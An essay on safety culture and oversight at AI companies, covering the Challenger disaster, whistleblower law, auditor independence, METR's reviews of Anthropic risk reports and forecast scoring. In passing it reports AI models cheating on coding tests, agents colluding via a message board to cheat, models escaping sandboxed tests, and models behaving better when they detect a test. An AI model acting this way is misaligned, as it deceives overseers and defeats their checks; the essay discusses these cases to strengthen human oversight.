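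Boeing's question would also suit AI companies. Employees who approve a model's safety tests know whether a manager has pressured them, even if they have no idea how likely human extinction is.

### Is a good culture enough?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some technologies would have disasters however carefully people ran them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he singled out systems that are both complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex.

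Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, in fields such as naval aviation, air traffic control and nuclear power. They found that even junior sailors on an aircraft carrier's deck could stop a landing if they saw a problem. The psychologist Karl Weick described the habits of such "high-reliability organisations", whose staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

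If Perrow is right, even an AI company with an excellent culture will have serious accidents once its systems are complex and fast enough, and it can avoid them only by simplifying the systems, slowing them down or not building them. The high-reliability researchers would expect careful companies to do much better than careless ones with the same technology.

Challenger is poor evidence for Perrow's theory, because one part failed in a way that engineers had described years earlier. Air traffic control supports his opponents' theory. Vaughan (2024) uses it as her contrasting case, a system that gets things "(mostly) right". But researchers who pick organisations for their good records may mistake luck for skill. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons and found so many near misses that he mostly sided with Perrow.

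Controllers and carrier crews also repeat similar tasks many times a day and soon learn about their mistakes. An AI company trains a new model every few months, and its abilities often surprise the people who built it. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that used a shared message board to cooperate on cheating closely resemble what Perrow described. Companies increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and if both learned from similar data, they could share a weakness and fail together, as the O-rings did.

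A good culture is therefore probably necessary at an AI company but not sufficient. David Robinson's advice to learn from aviation and nuclear power is probably easier to apply to alarms and launch reviews than to the models, because nobody understands the models as well as engineers understand an aircraft.

### Is the same thing happening at AI companies?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. He argued that companies were trusting unreliable AI agents with more and more because nothing terrible had happened yet, and were mistaking a lack of successful attacks for good security. The following month, Simon Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" involving coding agents. Six months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The damage was limited, so the breach is more like the O-ring erosion on earlier shuttle flights than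 the loss of Challenger. Whether the comparison holds depends on how companies treat the next few incidents.

Several of Vaughan's conditions are already present. One is **repeated small incidents**, including models that cheated on coding tests in 2025 and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of tests in 2026. Another is **schedule pressure**, which is just as well documented. When employees warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring, the executives cited release dates, much as Mulloy objected to a delay on the eve of the Challenger launch.

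There is less evidence of **structural secrecy**. OpenAI was slow to grasp what one of its own teams had seen the agents doing, which resembles the way NASA's briefings shrank, but this is a single case.

**Revised thresholds** are harder to establish at AI companies. Anthropic openly changed its policy when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, whereas NASA's engineers decided flight by flight how much damage a seal could take. An AI company would be doing the same if it allowed models to break out of one test in 1,000 and then, after a year without harm, allowed one in 500. No such case has become public, but that is only mildly reassuring, because AI companies keep most of their launch reviews confidential and outsiders saw NASA's reviews only after seven people had died.

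There is also no good evidence that staff have come to see these incidents as normal. OpenAI paused some training after the breach and later cancelled a launch when a model failed its safety tests. But an organisation can be strict about the dangers it recognises and still be lax about one it has got used to. NASA also stopped flights when it recognised a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once delayed a flight by two months over another booster problem.

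Successful fixes could also mislead AI companies. Jan Leike became more hopeful after changes to training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour. Similarly, each run of flights without O-ring damage convinced NASA's engineers that they understood the problem. Leike has better grounds for confidence if researchers know why the changes worked and have tested them in unfamiliar conditions. If they know only that the misbehaviour has stopped, it could return in new conditions, as the O-ring damage did in cold weather.

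Constant talk of catastrophe may not protect a company. "Catastrophe" was an official category at NASA, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same rating as the booster seals. Vaughan found that when Boisjoly warned in 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order", his readers took it as routine. If an AI company's chief executive often mentions disaster, employees may also take it as routine when a colleague says a model could be catastrophic. She would probably do better to describe what the model did in a particular test.

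The comparison has limits. The booster joints stayed broadly the same from flight to flight, so NASA's record was at least relevant to the next launch. A new AI model can differ greatly from the last one, which makes a safe history even weaker evidence. AI models may also behave better when they detect a test, which O-rings couldn't do. NASA had no rival about to launch a better shuttle, so it could stop flying for 32 months after Challenger and redesign the joint. An AI company that stopped for that long would fear losing its place to competitors. After a real loss of control, it might also have no chance to correct its mistake.

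Outsiders could look for normalization by comparing how a company responds to similar incidents over several years. If OpenAI's models escaped again in 2028 and the company published a paragraph in a safety report instead of pausing training, its staff would probably have become used to the danger, unless someone could point to better containment or a better understanding of the cause.

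## What lets employees report danger without being punished?

Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which keeps their names from the regulator. Staff at the US nuclear regulator can file a dissenting opinion that the agency must answer in writing. AI lab employees have weaker arrangements than either group. California has protected some of them since January 2026, and two frontier companies have published at least part of their reporting policies. But in the United States, an employee who tells a journalist or an outside researcher about a danger that breaks no law has very little protection.

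### Why better teams report more mistakes

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded rates. She suspected that their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. To check, she sent in a researcher who knew neither the error rates nor her theory, and he ranked the units by how openly staff discussed errors. His ranking closely matched the recorded rates.

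Edmondson later defined psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help and talk about errors, and they performed better. The earlier hospital study covered only eight units, too few to prove much, and the open units may have differed in other ways, but the arithmetic behind her explanation is sound. The number of reports is the number of errors times the share reported. A team that makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them files 16 reports, while a worse team that makes 30 and reports 20% files six.

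If reports to an AI company's safety hotline rose from 10 to 40 in a year, the company might have become more dangerous, or its staff might have become less afraid to report. An outsider could find out which by checking a sample of test logs for problems nobody had reported. If such problems had become rarer while reports rose, that would suggest staff had become less afraid. A growing share of reporters giving their names would also suggest trust.

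Some AI employees don't trust that they can report danger without being punished. One told AIWI, a whistleblower nonprofit, that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedures worked. A former insider reported that managers were automatically told which of their staff had taken the whistleblowing training. These people may not be typical, but a ban on dismissal wouldn't address their fears.

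### How pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier and told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. It works like this:

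1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of an incident, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. At least two analysts read the account. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
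4. NASA removes identifying details and adds many of the accounts to a database that anyone can search.

The FAA can't use these reports to penalise anyone. If it learns of a violation some other way, it still waives the fine or suspension as long as the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within 10 days and the FAA hasn't found them in violation in the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

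NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. They can show that a problem exists, but not how often it occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

Aviation's reporting system would need changes to work for AI. A pilot usually reports their own mistake and gains protection by doing so. An AI employee is more likely to report a superior's decision, and she needs protection from her employer more than from a regulator. Removing her name may not be enough to hide her identity, because perhaps five people know that a particular test of an unreleased model went wrong, whereas thousands of pilots land at Chicago every week.

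### How nuclear regulators handle dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for employees who think the agency is making a safety mistake. The employee first tries to settle the matter with a supervisor. If that fails, she files a "differing professional opinion", and the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people who had no part in the disputed decision. One of them comes from a list she proposes. The panel interviews her, studies the evidence and writes a report. A senior manager then decides and explains the decision to her in writing. She can appeal to a higher official and ask the agency to publish the documents. Personnel grievances and accusations of wrongdoing go through other procedures.

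Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence and should shut down until its owner proved it safe. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. The reactors kept running, but the agency had to give technical reasons that outsiders could later read and criticise.

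It is less clear whether the procedure is fair. The managers who make the final decision may have supported the policy being challenged. In 2018 Renée Pedersen, who had managed the programme, published an internal study of reprisals and their chilling effect on other staff. Some employees believed that raising differing views had hurt their careers. People with a grievance may have been more likely to tell her about it. Still, if a 50-year-old safety regulator that gives staff a formal right to dissent has this problem, a written policy won't prevent it at a young AI company.

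### What AI companies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published only the part of its policy that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling dangerous models. AIWI's rating table still lists only OpenAI's policy as public, but AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports the later publication.

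The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scores the policies out of 10 against international standards. The table combines its scores from *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026) with what the companies have published or told the institute.

| | Public policy, July 2026 | AI concerns covered | Who handles them | Score, Nov 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
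|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In part | Breaches of its scaling policy; others under an internal policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Any good-faith safety concern | Compliance team | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's code of conduct | Breaches of its safety framework and credible safety concerns | Not public | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | Only a summary | Breaches of its safety framework and credible safety concerns | Compliance and legal staff | 2.2 | 4.7 |
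| xAI | No | Violations of law | Compliance and legal staff | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The entries for unpublished policies are based on what the companies told the institute, and the xAI entries date from 2025. xAI said its policy covered safety concerns only if they involved breaking the law.

Small differences between the scores mean little. In its July scores, the institute gave OpenAI zero on whether investigators and anonymous reporters can exchange messages, although OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explicitly offers this. When the institute asked about disclosures to outsiders, including journalists, OpenAI said it broadly protects such disclosures. Its published policy protects reports to public authorities everywhere, but it mentions protection for talking to the media only in an appendix for EU staff and lists media leaks as misconduct.

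OpenAI's revised policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. Credible reports of misconduct, which includes intentional violations of the company's own AI safety rules, lead to an investigation. The company aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and give an update within 30. Safety concerns, such as dangerous model behavior or gaps in testing, get a review that OpenAI says is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team asks experts whether the right people made the relevant decision with enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee.

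The distinction makes some sense, because an engineer who thinks a test was too weak may simply disagree with colleagues who acted in good faith. But a review of who made the decision can end without anyone determining whether it was safe. The nuclear regulator's panel, by contrast, has to address the technical argument. OpenAI's policy also offers no appeal.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that OpenAI's revised policy at least partly addressed eight of the 13 improvements AIWI had recommended. But it saw no clear sign that the promise not to retaliate would be enforceable in court beyond what the law already requires. Most American employees work "at will", meaning a company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid.

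Anthropic sends reports about its scaling policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about Kaplan went to the company's president, another co-founder. Both would understand the subject, but each also owns shares worth billions of dollars and helped set the policy's direction. Anthropic has since added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries, but the institute still scores it zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

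A company can also earn good marks for its policy while treating critics with hostility. Meta's score more than doubled between November and July. Over the same period, it was enforcing an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. A Meta safety researcher could conclude from her treatment that criticizing the company publicly is risky, even though her book isn't about AI catastrophe.

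None of these companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives, how many it acts on or what happens to the people who make them. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its policy works but has not committed to publishing the results. AIWI notes that slightly more than half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so confidentiality doesn't justify publishing nothing.

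### Is it safer to report inside the company or outside?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays rewards to people who expose financial wrongdoing. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that about 75% of those who received rewards had first reported the problem inside their company, but that people who first reported internally made up 95% of documented retaliation cases.

If 75% of all whistleblowers reported internally first, as award winners did, they would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the rest: (95/75) ÷ (5/25) = 6.3. Award winners aren't typical, so the true ratio could be quite different. It is easy to believe that internal reporters face more retaliation, because a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about. But that supports anonymous reporting at least as much as external reporting, and a colleague can usually fix a faulty safety test faster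 than an outsider can.

### The law in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power over them or the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

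The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. AIWI found no commitment to these updates in OpenAI's policy, though the company may send them in practice. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, her employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude most of the workforce. The law protects a product engineer who comes across an alarming test result only if handling such risks is part of her job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Other state laws protect anyone who reports a crime or a breach of regulations, but not someone who reports a danger that is legal.

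In the **European Union**, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects former staff, contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it puts the burden on the employer to justify any punishment. It also protects people who go to the press in some cases, such as when authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. The directive protects an engineer in Dublin far more clearly than one in San Francisco, whose dismissal would normally go to American courts.

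**Britain** matters because Google DeepMind is based in London. Its law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken a rule. But a British appeal tribunal has interpreted "likely" to mean more probable than not, so an engineer who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might not be protected.

There is still no **US federal law** written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, after writing to OpenAI about its non-disclosure agreements. It would protect staff who report serious dangers to public safety, whether or not the conduct is illegal, as well as security failures that could let outsiders acquire the technology, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* and the text of the bill. It was still only a proposal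 in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, urged Congress to strengthen it. (Koch helps run AIWI.)

Congress is considering three broader bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California's protections would therefore remain in force if one of them passed.

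Existing federal law mainly protects employees who report a danger when it also involves deceiving investors. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, doesn't protect people who report only inside their company. An older law, Sarbanes-Oxley, does protect them, but it generally covers only companies with public shareholders. Anthropic went public in November, so an engineer there who tells her manager that the company misled shareholders about its safety tests should now have a legal protection that OpenAI's staff lack.

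### Dangerous but legal

Most whistleblower laws are written for cases where someone has broken a rule. "A Right to Warn" objected that the risks its signers feared weren't yet illegal. AIWI, commenting on its *Call on AI Companies* (2025), explained that employees who report a breach of a voluntary safety policy might have no legal protection unless their company has given them an enforceable right to report it.

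SB 53 has partly closed this gap by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking that framework now violates the act, so a covered employee can report it safely. But companies write the frameworks themselves and can revise them. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy might not be illegal.

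Under SB 53, an employee can also report a specific and substantial danger when no rule has been broken. This would help someone who has seen a model give working instructions for a pathogen. It would be less useful to someone like Jacob Coxon, who warned about the direction of the whole industry, because a court might find his fear sincere but not specific.

Removing the word "specific" would protect more people, but it would also make almost any disagreement about strategy a protected disclosure. Companies would then find it hard to dismiss a bad employee who had once warned of a disaster. It might be better to protect employees who report general fears to a regulator that keeps them confidential, and to require more evidence before protecting a public disclosure.

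### What companies have reason to keep secret

The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. (Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.) One unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

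An employee's report might contain trade secrets, even though the reporting policy itself does not. A file showing how a model helped design a pathogen could itself be dangerous, and details of an unpatched security flaw would be useful to thieves. A law that let any employee publish such material by calling it a safety concern would benefit rival companies and foreign governments.

This is a good reason to control who receives a report and what it contains, but not to prevent reporting. An investigator who wants to know whether a company skipped a test needs the plan, the dates and the name of whoever stopped it, but rarely the model or the dangerous answers it gave. Federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Someone reporting a danger that breaks no law doesn't clearly qualify,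 so Congress would need to extend this exception too.

AIWI offers a service for employees who aren't sure whether their concern is serious. They can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

### If a safety test is cut short

Suppose an engineer has planned ten days of tests to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her manager stops them after four days because the launch is a week away. The draft safety report describes the tests as complete.

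Her **manager**, or the manager's boss, could restart the tests that afternoon. If she works in California, SB 53 probably protects her if she tells them, because her job is to test for such risks and a false safety report may violate that law. She should put the concern in writing, because she might later have to prove that she raised it before anyone criticised her work.

If she works at OpenAI and uses its anonymous line, how she describes the problem could strongly affect whether it is investigated. If she writes "Four days is too short," she is raising a safety concern, which the compliance team could close after finding that the right executive approved the change. If she writes "My manager knowingly broke our testing policy and the report is false," she is alleging misconduct, which should lead to an investigation. She could wait up to 30 days for an update, by which time the launch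 would be more than three weeks past. Her anonymity would also offer little protection if only four colleagues knew about the original plan.

At Anthropic, she could report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer if the scaling policy required the full test. Otherwise she would have to rely on an internal policy that outsiders can't examine. At Google DeepMind in London, she could use the channels in Google's code of conduct. British law might protect her, but she would have to explain why harm was likely and not just possible.

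The **California attorney general** could investigate the report and seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 doesn't let him stop the launch. If the company sells the model in Europe, the employee could also tell the **AI Office**, though the directive might not protect her if she works in the United States. The **SEC** would be interested only if the company had misled investors.

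Analysts at a NASA-style body could compare her report with those from other labs and warn the whole industry, without naming her, that companies were shortening biological tests. A panel like the nuclear regulator's would decide whether four days was enough and, if she asked, publish its reasons. Either process would probably take months, so neither would stop next week's launch unless the company agreed to wait.

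In the United States, taking the story to a **journalist or an outside evaluator** would be the riskiest choice. OpenAI's promise to protect external reports covers those made to public authorities, and a nonprofit such as METR isn't one. The October dismissals show that a dispute over contact with such a group can end in losing a job. Copying files as evidence would add to the risk, because OpenAI treats taking documents out of its systems as theft unless the law protects the act. She would do better to write down the dates and file names and see an independent lawyer before contacting anyone else outside the company.

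## How can a company's own risk assessment be kept honest?

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research to be "very low". Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey couldn't support it. Assessments like this have three weak points: the company's employees write them, the company often pays whoever checks them, and hardly anyone later compares them with what happened. A field experiment in India shows that changing who chooses and pays checkers can make the checkers much more honest. AI companies have adopted only some of these changes.

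### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Anthropic relied on its employee survey because its models could already pass most of its automated tests for this risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questionnaire, whose most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

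Parts of the form also invited reassuring answers. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the follow-ups. But checking only the alarming answers biases the result even if everyone is sincere. Suppose four of the 16 really think the chance is above 50%, but two of them misread the question and choose the low answer. Three of the other 12 misread it and choose a higher one. The company follows up the five alarming answers, corrects three, and reports two worried employees when there are four.

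METR accepted the "very low" rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions neutrally and include an answer option such as "<1% chance".

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

METR could criticise the survey because its income didn't depend on Anthropic's approval. Many auditors do depend on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must file an environmental audit every year, and each factory used to hire and pay its own auditor. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But the usual price of an audit was less than the cost of taking the measurements, which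 suggests that some auditors weren't taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules for two years:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Other factories reported paying about 24,000.
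- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. Average emissions from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

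Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them all together. They argue that the changes support one another. Repeating some readings would do little to stop factories from seeking out lenient auditors if factories could still choose who audited them, and a factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings.

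### Who chooses and pays the auditors of AI companies?

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outside assessor who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also notes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

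A month later, six METR employees began working at Anthropic with its equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can make them remove some sensitive information but can't veto publication. METR raises its own money, including about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*.

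| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | Anthropic | METR, from funds it raises |
| Who repeats the measurements | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | No arrangement announced | No arrangement announced |
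| Extra pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | None announced | None announced |

Accenture's position is close to that of a Gujarat auditor under the old rules. METR's is better because Anthropic doesn't pay it, but Anthropic still decides whether to give it access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but that doesn't rule out other ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

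METR has acknowledged that this dependence affects its work. In early 2026 it assessed internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it let each company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that needing good working relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't think were central. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to assess, but a body with a legal right to enter the companies wouldn't face the same pressure.

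The government has started to set deadlines for outside audits, but companies still hire their own auditors. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January, so each company could choose its auditor before the standards it must meet are settled.

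Even a handful of qualified evaluators could be randomly assigned to companies and paid from a shared fund. Repeating the measurements is harder, because nobody knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing, since companies don't make standardised claims that can be cleanly verified and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She is right about the overall risk, but a second team could still rerun a sample of safety tests, check that safeguards were switched on or recount a survey. Recounting Anthropic's survey of 16 people would have revealed the missing answer.

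### What METR could and couldn't confirm

In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from "very low" in February. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as their best guess, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their agreement offers little reassurance about the next, more capable model.

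Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic had the right to veto this review, which predated the new terms, but it removed nothing. The review was also fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report.

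METR had far more access for its next assessment, in November, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

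### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review matters more for loss of control, because a model can escape long before release. A safety case also forces the company to state its assumptions, which gives critics specific claims to challenge.

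Safety cases can fail when the people writing them already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently finished a safety case for the fleet. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, hadn't checked it properly.

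A company could help keep its risk assessment honest by paying a separate team to write the strongest case that the model is dangerous. This would roughly double the work, and it would fail if the second team reported to the executive who wanted to launch the model.

### Scoring forecasts

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its February risk assessment, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The security blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the revised rating was still no worse than "low". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but nobody can calculate how wrong the February rating was, because it was given as "very low" rather than as a number.

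Forecasters use the Brier score to grade probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who had put a 2% chance on finding such a gap would have scored (1 − 0.02)², or about 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1.

The score rewards people for reporting what they believe. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will fail a test but reports 5% to please her manager. Her expected score is

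0.2 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.1825.

If she reports 20%, it is

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16.

Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q adds (q − p)² to her expected score, where lower is better, so she can't expect to gain by reporting a higher or lower probability than she believes.

The score on one forecast is almost no evidence of honesty, though. If the employee's belief is accurate, the model will pass four times out of five, and each time the dishonest forecast of 5% will score better than the honest 20%. Over ten independent forecasts, the honest answers would have the better total score about 62% of the time, and over 100, about 97% of the time.

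Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction. If it happens, there is no one left to do the scoring. In every world where someone is left, the best score goes to whoever said 0%, so a bonus based on the score would reward people for denying the danger. Companies could instead score forecasts of events that happen often enough to count, such as:

- whether a model will reach the internet from a sealed test within six months
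- whether an outside team will find a serious fault that the company's own tests missed
- whether the next model will cross a named capability threshold
- whether a safeguard will turn out to have been off for more than a week.

Track records on these questions would show which teams consistently understate trouble, and those teams' reassurance about larger risks would then deserve less weight. A good record wouldn't prove that someone is right about extinction.

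Some evidence suggests that forecasting works inside companies. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company, where employees bet on matters such as sales and project deadlines. The markets were more accurate than the companies' own experts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower. Google's markets were too optimistic about the company, but experienced traders bet against this bias and it shrank over time. An earlier study of Google's markets, by Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Zitzewitz, found more optimism among new employees and on days when Google's share price rose. This would be worrying at a company where most employees joined within the past year and own a lot of its shares. Neither study covered catastrophic risks.

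Scoring costs little, but it creates only a weak incentive. If a company paid a bonus of $10,000 × (1 − score), an employee who believed the probability was 20% but reported 5% would lose $225 on average, which is trivial if she holds shares worth millions. For scoring to keep her honest, she would have to care more about her reputation than about the bonus.

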